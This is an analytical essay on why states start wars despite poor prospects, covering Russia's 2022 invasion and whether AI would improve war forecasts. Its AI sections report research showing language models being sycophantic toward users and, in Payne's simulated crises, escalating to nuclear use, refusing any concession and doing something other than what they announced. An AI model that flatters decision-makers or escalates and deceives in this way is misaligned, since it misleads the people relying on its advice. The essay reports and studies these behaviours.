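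Many Western observers blame bad intelligence and advisers too frightened to tell Putin the truth. The FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, had surveyed Ukrainians and found them politically apathetic, distrustful of their leaders and worried mostly about the economy. These findings may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to conclude from them that Ukrainians would put up with an occupation. Putin was likely to welcome that conclusion, because in July 2021 he had published an essay describing Russians and Ukrainians as parts of one civilisation. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces, assured the security services that his army could do its part. When the war began, he told foreign officials that he commanded "the second most powerful Army in the world".

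Zabrodskyi and colleagues also found that the Russian army rewards dishonest reports. But their evidence is about officers in the field, and does not show who misled Putin or whether anyone meant to. American analysts, who had no reason to flatter him, also expected Russia to win quickly, so fear of the leader probably explains only part of the error.

A more important fault, according to the RUSI report, was that nobody seems to have asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong. The plan had no fallback and no points at which commanders would stop and reconsider, and no independent team had tried to find its weaknesses. In the report's assessment, the plan could still have succeeded if Russian forces had carried it out competently. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise blames supply problems and low readiness as well as poor planning.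 Putin had some reason to expect victory, but he was far more certain of it than the evidence justified.

### Prevention or opportunity?

The political scientist Barry Posen thinks Putin had another reason to attack besides the hope of an easy win. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen (2025) argues that Putin expected Ukraine to join NATO eventually, which would permanently shift the balance of power against Russia, and believed he was running out of time to prevent it without unacceptable losses. American and other NATO forces were training, arming and advising Ukraine more each year. Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, similarly said that Putin thought military action would only get harder.

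NATO had not given Ukraine a membership action plan, its usual programme for preparing new members. But Posen argues that the alliance had already done nearly everything such a plan involves, so Putin had to worry that admitting Ukraine would be "an afternoon's work".

The rival reading is that Putin had long wanted to control Ukraine and attacked because he thought he could do it easily. James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor defend a version of this in *Correspondence* (2026), an exchange with Posen. They say that Ukraine had no foreseeable prospect of joining NATO, and that the German chancellor had told Putin it would not join for thirty years. Western forces in Europe were also much smaller than in the Cold War. Putin had said for years that Ukrainians were not a separate nation, and he reportedly rejected peace deals that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. They add that he believed Ukraine's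 president was unpopular and the West divided. *Plan Z* compares the explanations on four points where their predictions differ, and finds the evidence on each hard to reconcile with a mainly defensive motive.

Posen raises a good objection to the view that Putin acted only from opportunism. If Putin simply wanted Ukraine, why didn't he take it in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and supported separatists in Donbas, and the Ukrainian army was in a terrible state? Goldgeier and Taylor can answer that he still hoped to control the country through political and economic pressure and smaller uses of force, and turned to a full invasion when these failed. But that answer narrows the disagreement, because in both accounts Putin thought he was losing Ukraine. They still disagree about whether he cared more about Russian security or Russian rule over Ukraine.

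Posen's article cannot settle this, because he assumes the theory of preventive war is sound and uses it to interpret incomplete facts. The article shows that prevention is a plausible motive, though he also says Russia's motives were probably mixed.

The difference matters for Mearsheimer's claim because it affects whether a better forecast would have prevented the war. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that Russia had a 30 per cent chance of winning but Putin believed it had 80 per cent. He would have valued war at 70 when it was really worth 20. If this was a war of opportunity and he valued peace at 40, he would not have attacked with an accurate forecast. If he saw peace as a steady loss worth only 15, he would have attacked even with an accurate forecast.

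The two readings also lead to different advice about helping a threatened country. Openly arming it makes an attack less attractive under the first reading, but gives the attacker a reason to attack sooner under the second. In an excerpt from his article published by Russia Matters (2025), Posen writes that after 2014 there may have been no way to strengthen Ukraine's defences without also threatening Russia with a new NATO ally on its border.

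However, Posen does not think that Putin expected to lose. In an interview for The International Security Podcast (2025), he said the Russians had a theory of how they would win quickly. Citing Mearsheimer's early work, he said that a leader needs a plan that looks tempting, and he described Russia's as a coup in Kyiv led by commandos and intelligence officers. The preventive motive made Ukraine an urgent problem, and with this plan war looked like a way to solve it. So whichever reading is right, the invasion is not an example of a state attacking when it expected to lose.

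### Why the errors persist

Secrecy gave Russian planners surprise and a huge advantage north of Kyiv. But even deputy heads of branches in the general staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand. Specialists advised on parts of the plan without knowing what it was for, so they could not object that it had too many lines of advance and too few troops for many of its tasks. Any government planning a surprise attack risks discovery by its victim if it consults more people, so the boldest plans probably get the least criticism.

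Leaders who want a war also tend to get encouraging advice, even when no one lies to them. Posen observes that they push their advisers to find a plan for a quick, easy victory. A leader who keeps rejecting discouraging plans is likely to end up with one from planners who were too optimistic. Posen speculates that if Putin had asked his generals instead of his intelligence services for the main plan, the generals might have told him that the army needed another five years.

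Even good analysts may forecast the opening battle and forget about the rest of the war. According to a newspaper report, American officials expected in February 2022 that Russia would win the "initial, tactical phase" of a war in Ukraine. That forecast left open whether Ukrainians would go on fighting afterwards. Friedman gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as another example. Senior officials made little systematic effort to study the long-term risks and assumed that they could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein had fallen. Military staffs can count tanks and measure distances, but they have much less evidence for predicting an insurgency.

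Other countries' reactions are also hard to predict, partly because they may not have decided yet. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021, Western governments correctly judged that it was not yet ready to invade and did little. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, Moscow concluded that it could finish its preparations faster than the West could respond, and its confidence that nobody would seriously interfere was an important reason for the invasion. Western governments then supplied Ukraine for years. According to *Orthodoxy, Empire and Security*, NATO also invited Sweden and Finland to join at its 2022 summit and decided to expand its rapid-deployment force from 40,000 to 300,000 troops. Misjudging how other countries will react seems to be a serious mistake, since initiators in Lindley and Schildkraut's data rarely won when another country came to the target's aid.

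Experience does little to correct these habits. Few leaders start more than one or two wars, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts take full credit for their successes and explain away their failures. According to Friedman, most national security organisations do not track how often their staff are right.

Overconfidence may also survive because it sometimes helps states. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulated a world of competing states and found that the overconfident ones came to outnumber the rest. A bold state can win by bluffing, or by taking risky opportunities that a cautious one would pass up, even if it sometimes fails. The simulation does show that a bias can make war more likely without harming the states that have it. But it is weak evidence about why today's governments are overconfident, because it is only a computer model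 and modern states seldom disappear after losing a war.

### Wars that leaders called off

Mearsheimer's defenders can reply that failed invasions attract more attention than the many wars leaders quietly dropped because they judged them unwinnable. One well-documented example is Operation Unthinkable. In the spring of 1945, Winston Churchill asked his military planners whether Britain and the United States could attack the Soviet Union that summer and force it to accept better terms for Poland. In their report of 22 May, the planners assumed that the attack would begin on 1 July with help from rearmed German troops, and found that the Western armies would still be outnumbered about four to one in infantry and two to one in armour.

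On 8 June the chiefs of staff advised Churchill that Britain could not count on a quick, limited success and would have to fight a long war against heavy odds. Two days later he asked them to study how to defend Britain instead. The planners had considered both a quick victory and a long war, and their assessment led Churchill to drop the idea of attacking. But Britain was exhausted and the United States showed no interest in such a war, so he might never have ordered the attack even if the planners had been more hopeful.

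Other leaders have rejected wars that they expected to win on the battlefield. Michaels describes how American leaders considered invading Cuba in October 1962, when the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. American forces could have overthrown the Cuban government, but the president's advisers worried about casualties, about finding a new government for the island, and that the Soviet Union would seize West Berlin in return. President Johnson considered attacking North Korea after it seized an American ship in 1968, as did President Nixon after it shot down an American aircraft in 1969. Both feared a wider war in Korea while their army was fighting in Vietnam.

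These cases support Mearsheimer's argument, that expected costs deter leaders, more than the popular version, that expected defeat deters them. The governments involved also considered what would happen after the first battle, which Russia's planners failed to do. Nobody knows how common such decisions are, because finding them takes records of private discussions that most governments keep secret.

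Even if leaders nearly always avoid wars they expect to lose, this may therefore do little to protect their neighbours. In 2022 Ukraine was strong enough to defeat Russia's plan, but its strength did not deter Russia because the planners had not recognised it. Much of that strength lay in Ukraine's reservists, its people's willingness to fight and the help other countries would later send, all hard to measure before the war.

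## Whether AI improves forecasts of who would win

Governments already use AI to analyse intelligence and prepare military plans. If it gave leaders more accurate forecasts, fewer of them might repeat the mistake Russia's planners made in 2022. Mearsheimer expects little to change. In the 2018 interview he called AI "a new twist" in warfare, but thought that how armies use their weapons would matter as much as ever. He gave a deeper reason in a Global Times interview, *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong* (Liu, Zhao and Yang, 2024). States compete, he said, because no higher authority can rescue them from a powerful neighbour with bad intentions, and AI does not provide such an authority. He expects AI to affect how states compete, as nuclear weapons did, but not their reasons for competing.

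The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens Mearsheimer's conclusion about deterrence. He himself says that nuclear weapons make a large conventional war less likely between two states that have them. A technology can therefore change how often deterrence works by changing what leaders expect from a war, even if the logic of deterrence stays the same. AI may do this in more ways than a new weapon would. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* compares it to electricity because armies build it into many other systems.

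### How better forecasts could prevent wars

The hopeful argument is that AI could prevent wars of mutual optimism. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 60 per cent and B put A's chance at 30, so A wanted at least 50 of the 100 units and B would give at most 40. Suppose the true figure is 45 per cent and AI analysis leads both sides to it. A would then accept as little as 35 and B would give as much as 55, so they could settle. They could also settle if their forecasts still differed slightly.

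CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* similarly argues that algorithms which reduce the uncertainty of war are likely to support deterrence, though it accepts that no algorithm can remove that uncertainty. Research on reconnaissance satellites, an older technology, gives this some support. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found that states with these satellites were significantly less likely to become involved in disputes with high casualties.

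However, states have reasons to keep rivals unsure of their strength. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in a 2008 model that a state may create this uncertainty on purpose, for example by arming unpredictably. If AI makes armies easier to assess, governments will probably put more effort into hiding and disguising them.

### When only one side has the forecast

A better forecast can help even if only one side has it. If A learns that its chance of winning is 45 per cent, while B still thinks it is 30, A lowers its demand to 35, which B will accept. But a more accurate forecast can also end a peace that depended on ignorance. Suppose both sides put A's chance at 30 per cent and have settled on that basis. A then develops an AI system that raises its true chance to 60 per cent, and B does not find out.

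| Estimates of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 60%, B says 30% | 50 | 40 | No |
| Both say 45% | 35 | 55 | Yes |
| A says 45%, B says 30% | 35 | 40 | Yes |
| Both say 30% | 20 | 40 | Yes |

A's new system moves the two states from the bottom row to the top one. A's estimate, which was too high in the original example, is now correct. The two sides still cannot settle, because better analysis on A's side corrects A's error but cannot make B believe in a strength that B has not seen.

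A could try to prove its strength, but this may be harder with AI than with older weapons. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) applies the bargaining model of war to military AI. If AI makes an army stronger and everyone knows it, weaker rivals should concede more and war should become less likely. But many of the planned uses of AI depend on speed, stealth and surprise, and a state that reveals them gives its enemy the chance to prepare. Lindsay concludes that if AI adds to military power without reducing uncertainty, miscalculation becomes more likely. In 1904, Japan likewise could not show Russia how strong it was without revealing its plan.

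Rivals will also struggle to estimate how capable each other's AI is. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that intelligence agencies can count ships, tanks and nuclear weapons and understand their physics. They can estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but experts dispute how to measure what an AI model can do, and nobody knows how a test score would translate into performance in battle. Even with weapons that could be counted, Americans in the 1950s badly overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had.

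Publishing the forecast would not solve the problem, since a weak state could also publish a forecast that it would win. A model that both sides could inspect might be more convincing, but it would be accurate only if each state entered its military secrets.

CSIS ran an experiment on part of this question in early 2023. It recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to play the leaders of a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. It randomly assigned the players to two groups, giving one an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI and telling the other only that this was unknown. CSIS had fixed the rival's moves in advance, making them more aggressive in each of three rounds.

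In the first round, the players chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and most players in both combined military steps with other measures, such as diplomacy. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But the experiment had only 29 players, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. The players who did not know the rival's AI level made more diplomatic approaches, and said that a shared understanding of both sides' AI would make the situation more stable. The experiment tested how knowledge of the rival's AI affected players' choices, and did not give them better forecasts of the war.

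Better forecasts would not help with commitment problems either, since these can lead to war even when both sides agree about their strength.

### Few wars to learn from

An AI system learns from examples, and there have been few wars between states. Lindley and Schildkraut's list contains only 79 in nearly two centuries. AI Frontiers adds that no two wars are the same. American forces collected huge amounts of data while fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, but those wars are poor guides to a war against another modern army. There are no examples of nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

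CSIS finds this partly reassuring. Because wars are rare, a system trained on past events would usually classify a rival's extra reconnaissance flights as routine rather than as the start of an attack. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the system worse at warning of real attacks. For example, a program that predicted peace every day would almost always be right, but it would have missed Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

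An enemy can also try to mislead the AI. According to AI Frontiers, recent Chinese war games have practised ways to "break intelligence" by distorting what an opponent's AI perceives. Developers have found it very hard to build models that resist such manipulation. Human analysts can be fooled too, as Ukraine's were in 2022 about the direction of Russia's main attack, but a state that relies on AI gives its enemies another target to deceive.

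It is hard to test a language model's forecasts on past wars because the text it was trained on may include how they ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this problem by using the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They gave leading models only the news available at each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, then asked 42 questions about what would happen next, along with some broader ones.

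Some models predicted the escalation before the attack began. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones, such as how governments would signal to each other or whether a leadership would hold together. Early on, they predicted that the parties would quickly contain the conflict. As the fighting spread, their forecasts shifted towards a longer war of attrition. The war was still going on in November, so the later forecasts were more accurate.

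Li and colleagues studied only the first days of one war, and newer models may do better. But the weakness they found resembles that of the human analysts who misjudged how Ukrainians and other governments would react to the 2022 invasion, and more computing power cannot reveal decisions that governments have not yet made.

### How AI advice reaches leaders

*Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect a state's choice to go to war. An automated defence system might respond to an apparent attack before any human had decided to fight. An AI decision-support system would give people forecasts or recommendations and leave the decision to them.

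Such systems already have some influence, because intelligence agencies use AI to collect and sort information that later reaches leaders. Contractors working with American special forces built a tool to predict Taliban attacks. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply AI for American defence or national security work. Scale AI advertises a version of Meta's model for planning military operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses.

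Erskine and Miller worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output too readily. They think language models make it worse because fluent text looks like the product of careful judgement. A president could formally make the decision but in practice do little more than approve a recommendation that nobody in the room could check.

AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to let a machine decide, at least for nuclear weapons, because they have great confidence in their own judgement and dictators are even less willing than elected leaders to give up control. It also cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. This is a good argument that leaders won't hand over the decision, but a weaker one that AI won't influence them indirectly. A leader who would never ask a chatbot whether to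 invade may still rely on an estimate of enemy strength that other officials got from an AI system.

There is little direct evidence about how senior officials would behave. Erskine and Miller describe an experiment by Paul Lushenko as the first to test how an AI system's features affect senior American officers' trust in it for strategic decisions. Automation bias does not always favour war, because a leader who trusts an AI system too readily will stay at peace if it correctly predicts a long and bloody stalemate.

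A leader may also receive several forecasts. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect different organisations to build their own systems, whose forecasts may differ. Such differences could expose errors, but they would also let a leader pick the most encouraging forecast.

Language models may make encouraging answers easier to get. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with its user, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Two experiments suggest how sycophancy might affect a decision about war, though neither tested whether a model changes its advice to suit a leader's known wishes.

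*The Prompt War* (2025) asked a model to score its support for an invasion in five types of situation, including a pre-emptive war and a war over spheres of influence. It asked each version of the question 100 times. Average scores were higher when the question said that victory was likely and that the public supported the war. The answers fit Mearsheimer's more careful claim, that poor prospects discourage an attack. But the experimenters told the model how likely victory was. If planners overstate that likelihood, a model that accepts their estimate will give equally overconfident advice.

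The larger experiment is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied the country making the decision and the wording, and ran every version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, three of the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when extra sentences described a danger to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when the country making the decision was North Korea.

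A model also often changed its advice when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An official who wanted a particular recommendation could often get it by asking again. Staff could instead treat this variation as a warning that the model had no firm basis for its answer, but only if someone asked the question several times and reported all the results.

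Other researchers disagree about whether such tools would improve leaders' judgement. Erskine and Miller summarise an argument by Karina Vold that decision-support systems could help commanders compare options and make up for human weaknesses such as fatigue. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) rejects optimism that AI could judge whether a war meets the traditional just-war requirement of a reasonable prospect of success, even though that requirement concerns probabilities. Renic argues that relying on such systems would keep leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom they need to ask the right questions.

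### Language models in simulated crises

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026, King's College London), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers rather than their advisers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21.

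The two imaginary states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who took risks. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

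At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

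Results differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 played cautiously and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games that ended on a set turn, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. Claude won all six of its matches against other models without a deadline and lost four of six with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

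The models' predictions are the most direct evidence on whether AI can forecast wars. They were fairly accurate in games without deadlines. Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. But the models could be badly wrong when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons and launch a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear strike, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war. Israeli intelligence made a similar error about Egypt in 1973.

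News coverage made the findings sound more alarming than they are. AI Frontiers writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, but that figure is the share of games in which they did so at least once, and each game contained about 31 decisions. When Jensen and colleagues asked models about one decision at a time, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent. If each decision in Payne's games had carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, about 45 per cent of the games would have included it. The number of decisions therefore explains only part of the gap between the studies. Payne's models were also responding to each other's escalation, and two of the three were different versions from those that Jensen and colleagues tested.

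AI Frontiers also objects that no government would give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons. American law calls for human control, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to the same principle in 2024. This objection applies more to the headlines than to Payne, who also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Payne wants to know how the models reason because officials may use them for analysis.

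A more serious objection is that the models may have refused to concede partly because the games did not reward a compromise that left both sides better off. Every game had a winner and a loser, and some prompts told the model that its opportunity might not come again. A player facing certain defeat on the final turn has nothing to lose by escalating. Under the expected-utility rule, such a player should fight at almost any odds if fighting does it little harm, because peace is worth no more to it than a lost war. Payne suggests other explanations for the refusals, including the models' training or a belief that any concession would ruin their reputation.

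In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. He runs hundreds of simulations of specific cases, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, after giving the model military doctrine and historical material. When a side uses nuclear weapons in these simulations, it is usually about to lose the conventional war, not facing a threat to its survival. Nuclear use generally stays limited, and the fighting most often ends in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Keay found a similar pattern in exercises with human players. This similarity is reassuring, but the two results are not fully independent, because the material he gives the model includes lessons from war games.

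Keay thinks simulations are more useful for exploring how a war might develop than for predicting who would win. That use is sensible, because even a model that forecast badly could have listed ways for Russia's 2022 plan to go wrong.

### The war on Iran

The Iran war, which began in February 2026, is the clearest recent case of a state using AI heavily in a war it started. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the first targets. The American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and choose targets.

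These results did not bring a clear victory. The American government declared victory repeatedly, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Khamenei's son had taken his place. In July, while Iran was still fighting, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of those American forces, reportedly told Washington that they had nearly run out of listed targets.

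Outsiders can study Russia's plan for Ukraine through captured orders, but they know less about what American and Israeli leaders expected. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with a military victory, and were surprised when the war did not bring one. If Feldstein is right, the leaders were too optimistic and did not attack expecting to fail. But this is an outside expert's judgement, and it does not show what forecast they had when they ordered the attack.

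It also does not show that AI gave them a bad forecast. Former officials told O'Connor that the targeting systems largely worked as programmed. Feldstein says the systems do not address whether more strikes will produce victory. In June, AI Frontiers found nothing linking AI to the decision to go to war. The systems helped with targeting, which is a narrower task than forecasting who would win, and any mistaken belief that successful targeting would win the war seems to have come from people.

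AI could still have contributed to the attack on Iran by making a quick victory look more likely. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that attackers often base hopes of an easy win on a new technology. Germany relied on its railways in 1914, and American leaders expected precision weapons to make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy. By Mearsheimer's logic, AI can therefore weaken deterrence if leaders merely believe it will shorten a war. Whether this happened before the attack on Iran will remain uncertain without records of what the leaders discussed.

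The causes of the war's worst known targeting error are also unsettled. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the basic problem to a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Other press reports, citing American officials, attribute the error to ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell how much of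 the error came from the software, the old record or the people who approved the strike.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed them up if it only copies what militaries already do. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters most. The same is true of forecasts about war, because national security organisations will not know whether AI has improved their forecasts unless they start comparing them with what happened.

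## When AI shortens the time to decide

A forecast can restrain leaders only if they have time to act on it. Mearsheimer's claim depends on a few people comparing war with peace before they give an order. AI can speed up surveillance, targeting and cyberattacks, which could weaken leaders' restraint. If striking first brings a large advantage, leaders who fear losing have a reason to attack before the enemy does. War can also begin without any leader choosing it if machines or local commanders respond to a threat before leaders have considered it.

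### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares two states in this position to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first but only a 30 per cent chance if B does, and both sides know this. The province is still worth 100 units and each side still loses 10 by fighting.

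| | Value of war to A | Value of war to B |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes first | 50 | 30 |
| B strikes first | 20 | 60 |

A will attack unless peace gives it at least 50, and B will attack unless peace gives it at least 60. There are only 100 units to divide, so no settlement can satisfy both. If A has 45 and B has 55, for example, each would gain 5 by striking first. In general, no settlement holds when the advantage of striking first (30 units here) is larger than the combined cost of fighting (20 units). These minimums were the same in the earlier example of mutual optimism, but here neither side is mistaken, so a better forecast would not make a settlement possible.

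Now the fear of losing pushes A towards war. The war is worth 50 to A if A attacks first, but only 20 if A waits and B attacks, because A would then probably lose. It would therefore be wrong to predict that A will stay at peace just because it would probably lose a war that B started.

A smaller first-strike advantage still allows a peaceful settlement, but a fragile one. Suppose A's chance of winning is 50 per cent if it strikes first and 40 per cent if B does. Neither state then gains by attacking without provocation if the settlement gives A between 40 and 50 units. With 45, for example, A would lose 5 by doing so. But if A is sure that B is about to attack, it expects 30 from waiting and 40 from striking first. A does better to strike whenever it puts the chance of an imminent attack above one in three, and the same is true of B. This would be a pre-emptive war, which a state starts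 because it believes that an attack is coming and that striking first is an advantage. Fearon thinks two governments should find it easy to avoid such a war by talking to each other, since neither wants it. But if their forces can move fast, they may not have enough time to talk.

Fearon also doubts that leaders often face the more extreme case, in which the advantage of striking first is so large that no settlement holds. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not conclude that one side would attack whatever they agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. Late in the crisis, they worried about the military risk of moving second, but they weighed it against the political disadvantages of attacking first. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually contribute to war by narrowing the range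 of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for bluffs and mistakes.

It is hard to say how often states attack for this reason. Lindley estimated that 29 per cent of the 79 wars he studied were pre-emptive or preventive, but he could not separate the two kinds because the datasets do not record how soon the initiator expected an attack. He suggests that striking first may have given these initiators a military advantage, which would help explain why they won nearly half their wars despite being weaker on average than their opponents.

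### Could a cyberattack paralyse an army?

Mearsheimer raised this question in the 2018 interview. Two large armies facing each other in a crisis would depend on communications networks that are vulnerable to cyberattack. If the first cyber strike paralysed the other army, the side that struck first would win, which would weaken deterrence. Deterrence would be stronger if the victim could still wreck the attacker's command system in return, because it would not matter who struck first. "I do not know the answers to these questions," he said, though he considered them centrally important. In the running example, the first possibility resembles the advantage of 30 units that rules out any settlement, while the second reduces the advantage to zero and restores the bargaining range to its full width of 20.

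This uncertainty fits poorly with his view that AI will leave conventional deterrence unchanged. If a first cyber strike can paralyse an army, software that finds network vulnerabilities faster should weaken deterrence. But Perry World House points out that AI also speeds up cyber defence, so it could instead strengthen deterrence.

An attacker would also struggle to predict whether its plan would work. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that a state cannot test a malware campaign on the real target. They were discussing attacks on nuclear forces, but the same is true of an army's networks. By Mearsheimer's reasoning, this doubt should discourage an attack, though less so when leaders are as overconfident as Russia's were in 2022.

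### Wars that no leader chose

A war could also begin without a deliberate decision to start one. The usual scenario has five steps:

1. Two states fear losing a war within hours, so their leaders allow software or local commanders to respond at once to certain threats.
2. During a crisis, one side's sensors or software mistake an accident or an exercise for an attack.
3. That side's forces respond as their orders allow, for instance by shooting down drones or disabling a radar.
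4. The other side's systems detect this response, which is a real attack, and strike back.
5. Leaders on both sides learn that they have suffered losses and that the enemy is attacking.

Leaders make the choice at step 1 and can still try to stop at step 5, but by then each has good evidence that the other is attacking. In the example with the smaller advantage, this evidence could easily raise A's estimate of the danger above one in three, giving A reason to launch a full attack.

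Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast as a "flash war", in which forces interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. Something similar happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and back up again, mostly within half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has similar authority over both armies in a conflict.

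Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that if AI speeds up conventional war, a nuclear-armed state may fear losing so quickly that its leaders will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It may then plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or give commanders advance authority to fire. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition, which leaves them less likely to catch a mistake.

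Automating retaliation can also seem to strengthen deterrence, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat if nobody has to find the courage to carry it out. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". But deterrence also requires the enemy to believe it will be safe if it holds back. Perry World House warns that automated or very fast punishment weakens this belief, because the enemy may doubt that anyone could call the punishment off.

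States have already experienced parts of this scenario with older technology. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. According to Rodriguez, the system showed only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would use far more. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows how close it came to causing a war. Less than two months later, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

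The Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack silenced the leadership. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. According to most accounts, after detecting a nuclear attack it would try to contact the general staff and, if it got no reply, pass authority to launch to local commanders. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified the planes.

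None of these cases involved machine learning, and no known war has begun through the whole sequence. The cases show that warning systems fail, that people trust faulty ones, and that a nuclear state has prepared to hand over the decision to retaliate. Any claim about how AI would change the risk is still a prediction. The simulated crises in which language models escalated under deadlines are weak evidence, because no state has given such models control of its forces.

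### Which nuclear states will take the risk?

A nuclear state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons and command system would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Horowitz argues that confidence in this capability largely determines how dangerously a state will use AI. Leaders who are sure they could retaliate later have little reason to respond within minutes, and can keep unreliable software out of the most dangerous tasks. But if they fear losing their arsenal, or dying before they can order its use, they may accept a higher risk of accidents to respond faster.

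This would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the centre of nuclear operations, while Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker, has taken more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2016 the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon, though outsiders dispute how near it is to deployment. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting. Autocrats may also like it because they fear their soldiers would disobey a launch order.

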